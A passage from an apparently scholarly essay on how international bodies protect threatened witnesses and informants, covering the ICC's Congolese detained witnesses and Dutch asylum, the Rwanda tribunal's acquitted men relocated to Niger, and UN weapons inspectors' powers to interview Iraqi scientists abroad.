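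The authorities outside the building decided how each stay ended. The UN's presence probably gave all these people time, and in Dili the staff's refusal to leave them mattered. But the East Timorese and the North Koreans escaped because the government outside let them go and another government let them in.

### When shelter becomes detention

Najibullah could have walked out of the compound any day, though he would have risked his life. An organization that houses a willing guest mainly needs the host state's tolerance. If its guards stop the guest from leaving, they are detaining that person. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which sets the standard for states, requires that any detention have a basis in law and that a court be able to review it without delay and order release.

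Few international organizations have the power to detain anyone. In *Djokaba Lambi Longa v. the Netherlands* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found it unthinkable that a criminal tribunal could not secure the attendance of witnesses, and inferred that it must be able to keep some of them in custody. An inspectorate that only gathers information could hardly claim the same power. It would also need to be careful with its security rules, because a reporter who has handed over their passport and can go out only with a guard's permission may count as detained.

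### Three prisoners come to The Hague

The Congolese authorities had held Floribert Ndjabu Ngabu, Sharif Manda Ndadza Dz'Na and Pierre-Célestin Mbodina Iribi for more than five years without trial, on suspicion of involvement in the killing of UN peacekeepers. Germain Katanga, a militia leader on trial at the Criminal Court over a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro, wanted them as defence witnesses. They testified that the Congolese government, including President Joseph Kabila, was responsible for the attack. They had accused their own government before an international body, much as a reporter would.

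Article 93(7) of the Rome Statute, the Criminal Court's founding treaty, allows a prisoner to come and testify if both the prisoner and the state holding them agree. The prisoner must remain in custody, and the Court must send them back "without delay" afterwards. In February 2011, Court staff met the men in Kinshasa and discussed why they would be sent back after testifying. The men arrived in March, finished testifying on 3 May and applied for Dutch asylum on 12 May.

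The Registry, which runs the Court's administration, wanted to send the men back at once. It feared that Congo would stop cooperating if the Court broke its promise. It also argued that the men's immunity as witnesses prevented the Dutch authorities from handling their asylum claims unless the Court's presidency lifted that immunity. The Dutch representatives replied that immunity matters only when someone brings proceedings against the person who has it, and the judges agreed that the Registry's argument was unfounded.

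The Dutch government accepted that it had to consider an asylum application, but maintained that the men were under the Court's jurisdiction and should stay in the Court's cells. It also wanted to rely on the Court's assessment of the danger.

### What the judges decided on 9 June 2011

In the International Criminal Court's *Decision on an Amicus Curiae application* (2011), the trial judges held that the Court has to protect witnesses from dangers that arise because they cooperated with it. It does not have to protect them from every human rights violation their government might commit, or decide whether they would face persecution as asylum law defines it.

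The judges accepted that the Court, as an international organization with legal personality, cannot disregard the customary rule of non-refoulement. But they reasoned that it cannot apply the rule in its ordinary sense, because it has no territory and is unlikely to keep long-term jurisdiction over a person who cannot go home. In their view, only a state with territory can apply the rule. The Court also cannot make a member state take such a person in. The Dutch authorities alone therefore had to work out what non-refoulement required of them.

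Even so, the judges refused to send the men back immediately. Their return would have prevented them from pursuing their asylum claims and deprived them of an effective remedy. Under article 44 of the headquarters agreement, Dutch officials transport people in the Court's custody between its premises and the point where they enter or leave the country. By requesting transport to the airport, the Court would also have been asking the Netherlands to violate the men's right to invoke non-refoulement.

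The judges also told the Registrar to let the witnesses have contact with their Dutch asylum lawyers as soon as possible, holding that nobody can really use an asylum procedure without meeting a lawyer. The Registry had refused to let the lawyers visit. Under the Court's arrangement with Congo, the witnesses also could not telephone anyone outside the detention centre without permission from the Congolese authorities, whom they feared. An organization that shelters a reporter would likewise need to allow contact with lawyers, especially if it had promised the home government anything about the reporter's communications.

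Earlier tribunals returned witnesses more readily. Irving's *Witnesses Located at the Seat of the Court* describes the case of Agnes Ntamabyariro, a former Rwandan justice minister who testified at the UN tribunal for Rwanda in 2006. She said that the Rwandan authorities had tortured her, and asked the tribunal for asylum. The tribunal sent her back, apparently without considering the request, although the only evidence for this is a press release from her lawyer. In the 1990s the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia returned Dragan Opačić to Bosnia after he testified that people there had pressured him to lie. A Dutch court saw no reason to review the tribunal's decision.

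### Promises from Kinshasa

Later that June, the judges ordered protective measures for the men's eventual return. The Court and the Congolese authorities would choose a suitable prison and specially trained guards. A member of the Court's witness unit could visit each man twice a week and talk to him in private, and an observer would attend any trial. According to International Justice Monitor's *Trial Chamber Orders Protective Measures, says Witnesses could be Returned* (2011), Congo's justice minister personally promised that no harm would come to the three.

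Congo also claimed that it did not know what the witnesses had said because the Court had kept their testimony confidential. The judges pointed out that all three had testified in public.

The Court's witness unit had concluded that the testimony did not increase the danger, because it told the Congolese authorities nothing they didn't already know. This reasoning would usually help a reporter, who is valuable to inspectors because they reveal something new. But it would exclude someone who only confirmed a known suspicion, even if their government was just as angry.

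On 24 August 2011 the judges found that the Congolese guarantees satisfied the Court's duty to protect the witnesses. The Court no longer had any reason of its own to keep the witnesses, but it could not send them home while their asylum claims were pending.

### Who could open the cell?

In December 2011, a Dutch court rejected the government's attempt to keep the men out of the asylum system. It held that they were on Dutch soil, could not ask any other state for protection there, and could not turn to the Criminal Court because that court had no territory. The government had six months to decide their claims, and it did not appeal.

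The men also wanted to be released from detention. In September 2012, a judge in The Hague found that the Criminal Court wanted to return them but could not, and that the Dutch asylum proceedings had no end in sight. He held that their detention had been unlawful since 24 August 2011, and gave the Dutch government four weeks to start talks with the Court on ending it.

Two weeks later, the European Court of Human Rights decided the case of a fourth Congolese prisoner, Bède Djokaba Lambi Longa. He had arrived on 27 March 2011 to testify for the defence of Thomas Lubanga, another militia leader, and had applied for asylum that June. The last Congolese detention order in his file had expired in July 2007. He withdrew his asylum claim in September 2012, but the European judges ruled anyway because they thought the question urgent after the decision in The Hague.

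Longa argued that the Netherlands was responsible for his detention because he was on its territory and it was considering his asylum claim. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. It held that a state can agree to host an international tribunal without becoming responsible for everything the tribunal does there. In the court's view, the legal ground for his detention was still the arrangement between Congo and the International Criminal Court, and would remain so until he went home or the Netherlands asked to take him over. The court also held that a host state does not have to review detention under such an arrangement. Agreeing to examine his asylum claim did not change this, because states don't generally have to let foreigners wait on their territory for the result.

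Irving objects that the Dutch proceedings kept the witnesses locked up, and that the European Court had treated a state's involvement as sufficient in an earlier case about cockle-fishing licences. This criticism seems fair. The ruling identified a legal ground for the detention but left the prisoner with no one in The Hague who would review it. Dutch appeal courts nevertheless followed *Longa* and held that the government did not have to take custody of the other three men.

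The Criminal Court's trial judges refused to review the detention as well. In October 2013 a majority held that Congo was detaining the men and the Court only had custody of them, so the men could ask the Congolese courts for release. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert dissented. She called the distinction artificial and said the men were seeking protection against Congo and would damage their asylum claims by turning to it for help. She would have ordered their release, but it isn't clear where they could have gone, since the Court could not give them permission to enter the Netherlands.

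### The appeal ruling and the return

On 20 January 2014 the appeal judges took up the matter on their own initiative. Under the International Criminal Court's *Order on the implementation of the cooperation agreement* (2014), the Court may hold people only in connection with its own judicial proceedings and could not serve as "an administrative detention unit for asylum seekers". Keeping the witnesses would also make states less willing to lend the Court prisoners.

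The majority ordered the Registrar to return the men to Congo without delay, after consulting the Netherlands. Under the transport rules, the men would be in the physical custody of the Netherlands once Dutch officers collected them for the drive to the airport. The Dutch government could then decide whether its own obligations required it to keep them. The appeal judges acknowledged that the Netherlands' duties to the Court under the headquarters agreement might conflict with its duties to the men under asylum law, and held that the Netherlands had to resolve any conflict.

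Judge Sang-Hyun Song dissented. He thought the Court had effectively ordered the detention when it suspended the men's return in June 2011, and therefore had to review the detention. According to International Justice Monitor, he would have sent the case back to the trial judges to decide whether the detention was legal.

The dissenting judges seem to have the better argument about the detention. The Court had a good reason to suspend the men's return, but in doing so it chose to keep them longer than its agreement with Congo allowed. If protecting one right allowed the Court to suspend its duty to return them, it is hard to see why protecting another did not allow it to suspend its duty to keep them locked up. Van den Wyngaert made the same point.

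The Netherlands finally took custody of the three on 4 June 2014, as the Court announced in *ICC transfers three detained witnesses to Dutch custody* (2014). By then Congo had guaranteed that they would not face the death penalty. On 27 June the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for immigration cases, rejected their asylum claims. According to Human Rights Watch's *Out of Sight Should Not Be Out of Mind* (2014), the reason was their suspected involvement in grave international crimes, and the council overruled a lower court by finding that their human rights would not be at risk in Congo.

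The Refugee Convention excludes people whom there are serious reasons to suspect of war crimes or crimes against humanity. But non-refoulement under human rights law protects even them from torture, so the Council of State also had to consider that danger. It relied on promises that Congo had made to the Criminal Court. The Netherlands had not negotiated these promises and had no role in monitoring them. The Coalition for the ICC's *ICC witnesses returned to DRC after asylum request rejected* reports that Amnesty International questioned whether a court should rely on unenforceable assurances given to somebody else. The promises were specific, and the Criminal Court's staff could check some of them by visiting, but the government that made them had already held the men for years without charging them.

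The Dutch authorities expelled the three Congolese witnesses on Sunday 6 July, according to *Netherlands Expels Three Congolese ICC Witnesses Seeking Asylum* (2014). The men's lawyers wrote in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Netherlands deports Congolese ICC witnesses to the DRC* (2014) that the men were handed over to Congolese border officials on 7 July. The Congolese authorities detained them on arrival, and the lawyers did not know where they were being held. Irving notes that they had still not stood trial a year and a half later.

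### Does non-refoulement bind the Court itself?

Pulvirenti argues that the judges were wrong to leave non-refoulement to the Netherlands. An international organization with legal personality has to obey customary international law, as the International Court of Justice indicated in a 1980 opinion about the World Health Organization and Egypt. Otherwise states could escape their duties by creating an organization to act for them. Non-refoulement is part of customary law, as the Criminal Court's own judges accepted, so the Criminal Court must obey it too.

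She responds to the problem of territory by arguing that the judges confused non-refoulement with asylum. Asylum requires a place where the person can stay, but non-refoulement is a duty not to send someone back, which an organization without territory can fulfill. Irving reaches a similar conclusion from the duty to protect witnesses. The Court would be asking whether its own decision to hand over a person in its control would expose that person to serious harm, not supervising Congo's prisons in general.

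This is convincing about the duty itself. An organization that drives a reporter to the border and hands them to the police has done something wrong, regardless of who owns the road. But if the organization doesn't send the person back, they still need somewhere to stay. The Criminal Court could not keep the witnesses in its cells indefinitely, had no power to let them into the Netherlands, and could not force another state to take them.

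Pulvirenti recognizes this difficulty and treats the duty as one of due diligence, which would require the Court to take every reasonable step to find a safe place. She proposes extending the agreements under which some states already accept the Court's threatened witnesses, and reporting uncooperative states to the assembly of the Court's members. She concedes that the Court would still depend on states' political interests, and that few states would want people suspected of serious crimes. Some scholars propose instead that the Netherlands take such witnesses as a last resort, by analogy with its duty to provide a prison for convicted people whom no other state accepts. Irving rejects the analogy because the Rome Statute imposes that duty only for prison sentences.

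Another proposal is to leave detained witnesses in their own country and let them testify by video. That would avoid an asylum claim in The Hague but would leave the witnesses with the government they are accusing. For an inspectorate, this approach would do more to spare the host country an unwanted resident than to protect the reporter.

### Witnesses who arrived free

The Congolese witnesses were unusually hard to help because they were prisoners and suspects. Two other witnesses, who were free, applied for Dutch asylum in January 2011, and Irving reports that they succeeded. Their names and country remain confidential. The Criminal Court had already promised not to send them home and was looking for a state to take them. They preferred the Dutch procedure partly because they did not know whether the Court's scheme would give them the same rights as the Refugee Convention gives refugees.

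A reporter would probably have more in common with these two. Nobody would have transferred the reporter to the organization on condition that it return them, and the reporter would be accused of leaking secrets rather than of war crimes. The organization could help by bringing the reporter to the host state lawfully and making sure they had a lawyer who could file a claim.

The International Criminal Court's headquarters agreement exempts witnesses from immigration restrictions when they travel to testify, and protects them from arrest for earlier acts to the extent their testimony requires. But under the Dutch law that implements the Rome Statute, witnesses lose this protection from arrest if they stay after having had fifteen consecutive days in which they could leave.

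## Can an international organization obtain residence for someone by agreement with a state?

An international organization can obtain residence for someone if a state agrees to grant it. The International Criminal Court has moved threatened witnesses abroad this way for years. But the person is safe only as long as the state honors the agreement. In December 2021 eight Rwandans flew to Niger under an agreement between its government and the United Nations, and Niger ordered them to leave 22 days later.

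### How the Criminal Court finds a country for a witness

Article 68(1) of the Rome Statute requires the International Criminal Court to take "appropriate measures" to protect witnesses. The most drastic measure is moving them to another country. Irving explains in *Witnesses Located at the Seat of the Court* that Court staff assess the danger from the moment they identify a possible witness, because the risk can begin as soon as someone sees that person talking to the staff. Most witnesses who travel to The Hague therefore have protection in place before they arrive.

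The prosecutor or a defence lawyer applies for the witness to join the Court's protection programme. The witness unit assesses the danger, and the Registrar, who heads the Court's administration, decides whether to admit the witness. In 2008 the appeals judges held that prosecutors could not relocate witnesses on their own, and stressed how deeply a move can affect someone's life. If the prosecutor and the Registrar disagree, the judges settle the dispute. A witness who joins signs an agreement with the Court on the programme's terms.

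The Registrar then needs a country that will accept the person. Rule 16(4) of the Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence allows the Registrar to negotiate relocation agreements with states on the Court's behalf. These can cover witnesses, victims and anyone else the testimony puts at risk, which would include a reporter's family. The agreements may remain confidential. They set general terms, and the state can still refuse a particular person. Irving points out that the country where the crimes took place has a duty to help protect witnesses, while other states accept relocated witnesses voluntarily.

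Too few states volunteer to take witnesses. By the early 2020s, the Court had roughly two dozen agreements and more than 120 member states. It publishes the total number of agreements but usually doesn't name its partners. It has repeatedly told its members that it needs more agreements, especially with countries near the witnesses' homes, where people could keep their language and some of their old way of life. According to Irving, a witness who sees the Court struggling to find a country may stop trusting it and ask the Netherlands for asylum instead.

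### Permits, new names and bills

The receiving state's immigration authority issues the residence permit under that state's law, so two witnesses from the same trial may have different rights. Some states pay for the witnesses they take in. In 2010, the Court created a Special Fund for Relocations for states that are willing to take witnesses but cannot afford to. Other governments contribute to the fund voluntarily.

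If a witness needs a new name, the receiving state has to supply that too, because it controls the registers in which the name must appear. Some countries have no law allowing this for a foreign court's witness and might offer residence only under the real name. An organization that wants a new identity for a reporter should agree on this with the state before the reporter arrives, because it will have little bargaining power afterwards.

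The Criminal Court's rules also cover people it acquits or releases. Rule 185 requires the Court to take their views into account and arrange their transfer to a state that must receive them or one that agrees to. Belgium accepted Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Ivory Coast, within weeks of his acquittal in January 2019. His co-defendant Charles Blé Goudé, acquitted the same day, stayed in the Netherlands until 2022, when Ivory Coast gave him a passport and he went home.

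### The safe house in Arusha

The UN Security Council created the tribunal for Rwanda in 1994 to try people for that year's genocide. The tribunal sat in Arusha, Tanzania, and its statute did not say what should happen to people who were freed but could not go home. The Council noted this omission in 2020.

By 2021 nine men were living in a guarded house in Arusha without identity papers. The tribunal had acquitted five of them, and the other four had served their sentences. André Ntagerura, a former transport minister, had waited the longest, since his acquittal at trial in 2004. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported that many countries had refused to let the men in, including those where their families lived and those that had arrested them. Rwanda said they could return, but they were afraid to.

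One of the nine, the former foreign minister Jérôme Bicamumpaka, had relatives who were Canadian citizens, but Canada would not admit him. He died in a Kenyan hospital in May 2022, and nine days later Canada agreed to receive his remains.

Governments were much more willing to accept the tribunal's prisoners than the men who were free. In *The United Nations legacy of international criminal justice*, Turner (2026) counts 22 countries that signed agreements to imprison convicted people, and only one that signed an agreement to house the free men. Turner is a Montreal lawyer who argues for the men's resettlement, but the contrast is plausible. A government knows where a prisoner will be and roughly when the sentence will end, whereas a free man may stay for life and send for his family.

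### What Niger promised

Niger and the UN signed their agreement on 15 November 2021. Niger agreed to give the men permanent residence free of charge, and to issue them identity papers within three months of their arrival. The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, the UN court that had taken over the tribunal's remaining work, promised to pay for their housing for the first year and to give each man 10,000 dollars to settle in.

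Innocent Sagahutu, a former army captain who had served his sentence, said the men had three days' notice of the move. Each signed a statement that he was going voluntarily. Bicamumpaka refused because Niger had no hospital that could treat him, and the Mechanism's Registrar reportedly told him to leave the house in Arusha by 22 December. The Mechanism's president suspended that instruction.

The other eight flew out on the evening of 5 December, though the Registrar's filing, IRMCT's *Dix-septième rapport bimestriel du Greffier* (2025), dates the relocation to 6 December.

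Their lives improved at first. Niger gave them residence permits, which they used to buy SIM cards and open bank accounts. But the permits lasted only a year at a time, although the agreement provided for permanent residence. On 13 December the Mechanism's president, Carmel Agius, announced the agreement to the Security Council as a milestone. Rwanda's ambassador complained at the same meeting that nobody had informed her government.

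Around Christmas, Nigerien officials took the permits back, supposedly to correct them. On 27 December Niger's interior minister ordered the men to leave within seven days and banned them from the country permanently "for diplomatic reasons".

### What the judges ordered

Counsel for three of the acquitted men applied to the Mechanism on 29 December. Two days later, Judge Joseph Masanche ordered Niger to suspend the expulsion and let the men stay. Niger suspended the expulsion for 30 days but never accepted that the judge could give it orders. Its lawyer replied in January 2022 that the men were a threat to public order, and that the two sides had to settle any dispute over the agreement by negotiation or another method they both accepted. According to *The punishment of the stateless ICTR "migrants"* (Nduwayezu, 2022), the lawyer did not address whether Niger had broken the agreement.

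On 7 February the judge ordered the Registrar to bring the men back to Arusha until another state would take them. Tanzania refused. Its headquarters agreement with the UN required it to help acquitted and released people stay temporarily, but it argued that this duty ended when the men left for Niger. The judge then told the Registrar to try harder with Niger and other countries, and found that the men had already received all the help a court could give them.

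Peter Robinson, counsel for the acquitted officer François-Xavier Nzuwonemeye, saw another way to get the men out. The headquarters agreements oblige Tanzania and the Netherlands to admit people whose presence at the Mechanism is required, so the men's lawyers asked the appeals judges to hold a hearing with the men present. The judges refused on 27 May. By Robinson's account, they held that the Mechanism's duty to ensure the men's welfare required it only to encourage a diplomatic solution.

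The idea was ingenious, but the judges would have been calling a hearing mainly to get the men into Tanzania, where they would be safer. That is close to appointing a reporter to the staff so that the reporter can get travel papers. Tanzania would also have asked when the men were going to leave.

### Confinement in Niamey

Police surrounded the men's house in Niamey, Niger's capital. For the first six months the men left only for medical emergencies, and a restaurant owner came to sell them food. From March 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross visited them as it visits prisoners, and paid for medicine. Sagahutu said he would rather have been in the UN's detention centre in Arusha. Robinson admitted that the lawyers were afraid to push Niger too hard in case it sent the men to Rwanda.

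The soldiers who overthrew Niger's president in July 2023 did not free the men either. Robinson told Issa (2025), in *Zigiranyirazo's death brings back into focus fate of 'stateless' Rwandans*, that by August 2025 they could go shopping or to the doctor with a police escort. The government still had their residence papers, so they could not open bank accounts or buy on credit. It had neither carried out the expulsion order nor withdrawn it.

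Three of the eight have died in Niger. According to the IRMCT filing, Tharcisse Muvunyi died on 9 June 2023, Anatole Nsengiyumva on 7 May 2024 and Protais Zigiranyirazo on 4 August 2025. They were between about 70 and 87 years old, so their deaths alone are not evidence of neglect. But Zigiranyirazo had been waiting for a home since the appeals judges acquitted him in 2009. Turner wrote in July 2026 that Ntagerura needed a medical evacuation, that a hospital in a safe country was waiting for him, and that the Mechanism had not agreed to arrange it.

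The men spent their first UN payment on lawyers in Niger, and the Mechanism initially refused to replace it. The judge later held that the Mechanism's duty of care continued, because the relocation had apparently not followed the terms of the agreement, and ordered it to pay each man another 10,000 dollars. The Mechanism's president also barred the Registrar from paying their living costs for 2024 or later without a judge's order, so the men had to keep going back to court for money.

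### The proposal to send them to Rwanda

In July 2024 Judge Masanche responded to the men's application for 2025 by asking them to explain why they could not go to Rwanda, and why he should not then end their support in Niger. He also invited the Registrar to open talks with the Rwandan government about guarantees for their safety. While he considered the answers, he had the Registrar renew the lease and pay the men monthly.

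The men replied that Rwanda treated them as enemies of the state and had broken its assurances about other people who returned. On 21 November 2025 the judge still called Rwanda "a safe and durable solution". He described the danger as "very general and speculative at this juncture", and gave weight to Rwanda's consistent assurances and the international attention on the case. He told the Registrar to negotiate safety guarantees, apparently only for men who agreed to go. He also held that the Mechanism would have no duty to support the men after 31 December 2026.

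The judge had reason to consider Rwanda, because it is the men's country of nationality and has a duty to take them back. His reliance on international attention is less convincing, because much of that attention comes from the Mechanism's own proceedings and the Mechanism may soon close.

The assurances are also hard to reconcile with what Rwandan officials say at home. According to Turner, the judge's decision records that in September 2024 officials and others described a possible offer from another country as an attempt to disrupt Rwanda's security. The New Times reported in 2022 that the tribunal had acquitted some of the eight, but the same article described all of them as "considered to be among the masterminds" of the genocide. Even if a government promises not to retry someone, it can't easily guarantee that the public will accept the acquittal.

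The ruling does not force the men to leave Niger. But they have no papers and no way to support themselves there, so the end of UN support would leave them with very little choice.

### Will the Mechanism close?

The Mechanism's mandate continues for two years at a time unless the Security Council decides otherwise, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia wants a fixed date for handing over the Mechanism's remaining functions. Latif (2026), in *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?*, reported on 27 July that China supported Russia and that most other members opposed setting a closing date. The prosecutor's term had expired on 30 June, and the Council had not yet agreed to extend it.

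The Council's next three resolutions concerned the Central African Republic, Sudan and Haiti. It adopted the Haiti resolution on 29 September (Xinhua, *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force*, 2026), so the Mechanism's future was still undecided then.

In June the Mechanism's president, Graciela Gatti Santana, presented a plan to shrink it. The plan would transfer the archives to the UN Secretariat and keep a few judicial functions, such as witness protection and decisions on releasing prisoners. IRMCT's *President Gatti Santana briefs the UN Security Council* also records her reminder that the UN has continuing responsibilities to the people in its care. But the functions she listed did not include finding a home for people the tribunal had acquitted or released. The Mechanism has also proposed moving some of its functions to Kigali, Rwanda's capital (Nduwayezu,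 2026, *Will Rwanda be the graveyard of the Arusha "white elephant"?*), which is unlikely to reassure the men in Niamey.

Five of them are left. In November 2025 the Registrar was discussing with their lawyers two states that might take them, neither named publicly, and was asking Niger to ease the restrictions. The Security Council's working group on tribunals mentioned the problem in its report that December but made no recommendations. A reporter may also need protection after an inspectorate has closed, so a relocation agreement should name the body that will take over the organization's duties.

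### Why the agreement failed

Niger's promise of permanent residence was clear and legally binding, but the UN had no effective way to enforce it. By Niger's account, the agreement allowed disputes to be settled only by negotiation or a method that both sides accepted, so a government could avoid a ruling by withholding its consent. The judge's orders depended on the general duty of UN members to cooperate with the tribunals. Only the Security Council could have put real pressure on Niger, but it went no further than asking states to help.

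The UN also had little it could withhold from the Nigerien government. The payments promised in December 2021 were for the men and their housing, so the government would not have lost any money by expelling them.

Rwanda probably influenced Niger's decision, though nobody has proved it. Niger ordered the men's expulsion two weeks after the ambassador's complaint, citing diplomatic reasons. Their Nigerien lawyer blamed Rwanda but offered no evidence. In 2024 the judge thought it unlikely that any African country would accept the men without Rwanda's tacit approval. He relied on a report by the Registrar, who had heard similar views from diplomats in Africa and elsewhere. Robinson said in 2025 that the search for another country had almost stopped because of Rwanda's objections.

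Turner disputes that no country would take them. She calculates that the Registrar contacted 45 or 46 governments in four years, less than a quarter of the UN's members, and that these included only a handful of the states that had agreed to take prisoners. Her criticism of the effort is fair, but it does not show that any other state would have agreed. A reporter's home government may be far more powerful than Rwanda, and the receiving state would have to withstand its pressure for years.

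### Terms that might have helped

The UN could have insisted on permanent papers before anyone travelled. Niger had three months after the men arrived to issue them, and it changed its mind within a month. If the UN had insisted, the men would have learned of any refusal while they were still in Arusha. But officials took back the permits the men did have, and they could have taken permanent ones too. A travel document the men could keep would have been more useful, because it would have let them look for another country without Niger's help.

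A second state could have agreed in advance to admit them if Niger expelled them, much as Zambia promised to readmit Namibian students. The UN had needed 17 years to find the first state for Ntagerura, so a second may have been impossible to find. Finding one should be easier for a reporter who has never faced a genocide charge. Two or three friendly governments might each agree to act as a fallback for the others, which would also spread the diplomatic burden.

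A right to return to Arusha looks more realistic, because Tanzania had already tolerated the men's presence for years. The UN could have asked Tanzania to extend its existing duty until Niger had issued permanent papers and the men had lived there for, say, two years. Tanzania would probably have wanted a firm end date and some money. The Mechanism could also have kept the safe house open during that time, instead of trying to move out its last resident within weeks.

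A longer notice period would have been a small burden on Niger. Seven days is too short to find a country for anyone, but with six months' notice the Registrar could have approached other governments before the police arrived. The agreement could also have barred Niger from sending the men to Rwanda without their consent, and sent disputes to an arbitrator who could order Niger to wait. Niger might have ignored the arbitrator too, but it would have had a harder time denying the authority of an arbitrator it had agreed to.

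Agius announced the agreement eight days after the flight, before Niger had issued the permanent papers. The Criminal Court avoids such publicity by keeping its agreements confidential, and an organization that relocates a reporter should do the same. But the home government may still find out, so before it signs, the receiving government should know who is likely to object and how strongly.

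## Could United Nations weapons inspectors take Iraqi informants abroad?

In November 2002, UN weapons inspectors gained the legal power to take informants and their families out of Iraq, but they never took anyone. Few Iraqis would even speak to the inspectors alone in Baghdad, and the inspections ended after less than four months. The case is still the closest precedent for an inspectorate that wants to protect its sources. Iraq had a binding duty to let informants leave, but no government had promised to take them in, whereas the Rwandans who went to Niger at least had a government's promise of residence.

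### What resolution 1441 ordered

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish lawyer Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme.

Inspectors had learned a lot from interviews in the 1990s, but Iraqi officials sometimes sat in, interrupted and clearly frightened the person answering. Blix (2003) said in *An Update on Inspection* that this was why the Security Council included a right to private interviews in resolution 1441, which it adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002.

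Paragraph 5 of *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* requires Iraq to give the inspectors private access to anyone they wish to interview. The inspectors may hold interviews "inside or outside of Iraq" and "may facilitate the travel of those interviewed and family members". The inspectors alone decide whether an Iraqi observer may attend.

The UN Security Council (2002) acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it give UN members binding orders. Dumitru Mazilu had much weaker legal support when Romania kept him at home, because the International Court of Justice never held that Romania had to let him travel. Iraq also faced an unusually severe penalty. Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* explained that the Council could treat interference with the interviews as a "material breach", which might lead to war. Few inspectorates will have the threat of American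 military force behind their requests to let people leave a country.

The resolution did not require any other state to admit the informants. The Council could have ordered UN members to issue visas, but it only asked them to support the inspectors, for example by suggesting people to interview. Paragraph 5 does not mention residence or what happens to a family after the interview, so "travel" could mean a week abroad and a flight back to Baghdad.

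An earlier case shows why this mattered. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. He fled to Jordan in August 1995, and UN and IAEA inspectors were able to question him in Amman that month because Jordan's king had given him asylum. Kamel went home the following February after Iraq promised to pardon him, and was dead within days. Asylum in Jordan had given the inspectors the interview they needed, but it had not given Kamel a place where he could bear to live permanently.

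### "Defection agency"

The United States argued that Iraqi scientists had to leave the country to feel safe enough to talk (Dawn, December 2002). In January Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said that Saddam had ordered the killing of any scientist who cooperated in an interview, along with the scientist's family. Much of what American officials said about Iraq that winter was wrong, but Iraqi scientists had their own reasons to be afraid. An Iraqi official, Amin, promised that the government would not threaten anyone who preferred an interview abroad (PBS, 2002), but probably few scientists would have risked their children's lives on that promise.

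In early December the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC to court defectors aggressively. Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists* reports that some American officials wanted to remove weapons experts by force if they would not go willingly. Blix refused, saying that his inspectors were not going to "abduct anybody" and were not a "defection agency".

Blix did not reject interviews abroad altogether. At a press conference on 15 November, he said that he understood the need for them and that defectors had been a very important source. He doubted whether taking people out was practical if their government did not want them to go, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the war. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, Blix (2002) told the Council on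 19 December that such interviews remained an option and that Iraq would have to cooperate. But he could not take anyone abroad without their consent, and he wanted to examine the practical arrangements carefully.

Blix was right to require consent. The resolution gave the inspectors rights against the Iraqi government, and it would be strange to read it as letting them put an unwilling scientist on a plane. Guards who kept him abroad would also have been detaining him without a clear legal basis. Still, a compulsory summons would have had one advantage for the scientist, who could have told the police that he had no choice. Under Blix's rule, the Iraqi government would know that anyone who boarded the plane had volunteered.

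Relatives made it harder to take informants abroad. The resolution covered "family members" without saying which relatives counted. A scientist might bring a spouse and children and leave behind parents, brothers and cousins whom the government could punish. If the inspectors took all of them, one interview might require homes abroad for twenty or thirty people. Fewer governments will want to receive a family when an organization protects more of its members.

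Blix also had to protect the reputation of the inspectors, whom Iraqi officials were already accusing of spying. When the Council created UNMOVIC in 1999, it wanted international civil servants with no ties to national intelligence services. Blix later told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that his mandate came from the Council, not from the CIA or the American or British government. Helping scientists defect to the United States would have given Iraq a plausible excuse to obstruct every other interview. This objection applies to recruiting defectors, but it is much weaker against finding a safe country for someone who is in danger because they have already talked.

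### How many people talked?

UNMOVIC first needed names, so in December it asked Iraq to list everyone who had worked on the country's banned weapons programmes. Iraq named about 400 people, although the earlier UN inspectors had known of more than 3,500 such people from interviews, documents and other sources. Iraq later added to the list.

UNMOVIC then began asking people to come to private interviews in Baghdad.

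| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked | Private interviews accepted or held |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March, when the inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

The first eleven all insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on speaking at the government's monitoring office. Blix suggested that they may have wanted evidence that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. This seems very likely, because an official in the room, though intimidating, can confirm that the scientist kept quiet, which no one can do after a private interview. Some people asked to tape their interviews instead, probably for the same reason.

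Iraq promised on 20 January to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council*, reported that three people who had refused changed their minds just before he arrived in Baghdad for talks on 8 February. Seven more accepted in the week before his briefing of 7 March. The timing suggests that the government was deciding who would talk, or at least when. If so, the witnesses had little independence even when they were interviewed in private.

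The IAEA had slightly better access to interviewees but no more success in interviewing them privately. It interviewed 17 people at places it chose, but only two agreed to speak alone and without being recorded, according to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), which the Iraq Inquiry quotes.

Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA held an interview abroad. *Time* had reported that UNMOVIC was determined to hold some before Blix's report of 27 January. At the end of February, UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) still described the "practical modalities" as under examination. On 7 March Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council that undue influence was difficult to rule out in interviews inside Iraq, that interviews abroad might rule it out, and that he intended to request some shortly.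 The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day. The IAEA said that it had settled its arrangements for interviews abroad before the inspections stopped.

Nobody found out whether an Iraqi scientist would have accepted, whether Iraq would have let the scientist's family leave, or which country would have let them stay. Four months was evidently too short to settle these questions from scratch. The inspectors had an air shuttle to Cyprus and an office there, so finding a place to hold the interview was probably easier.

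### Would interviews abroad have changed anything?

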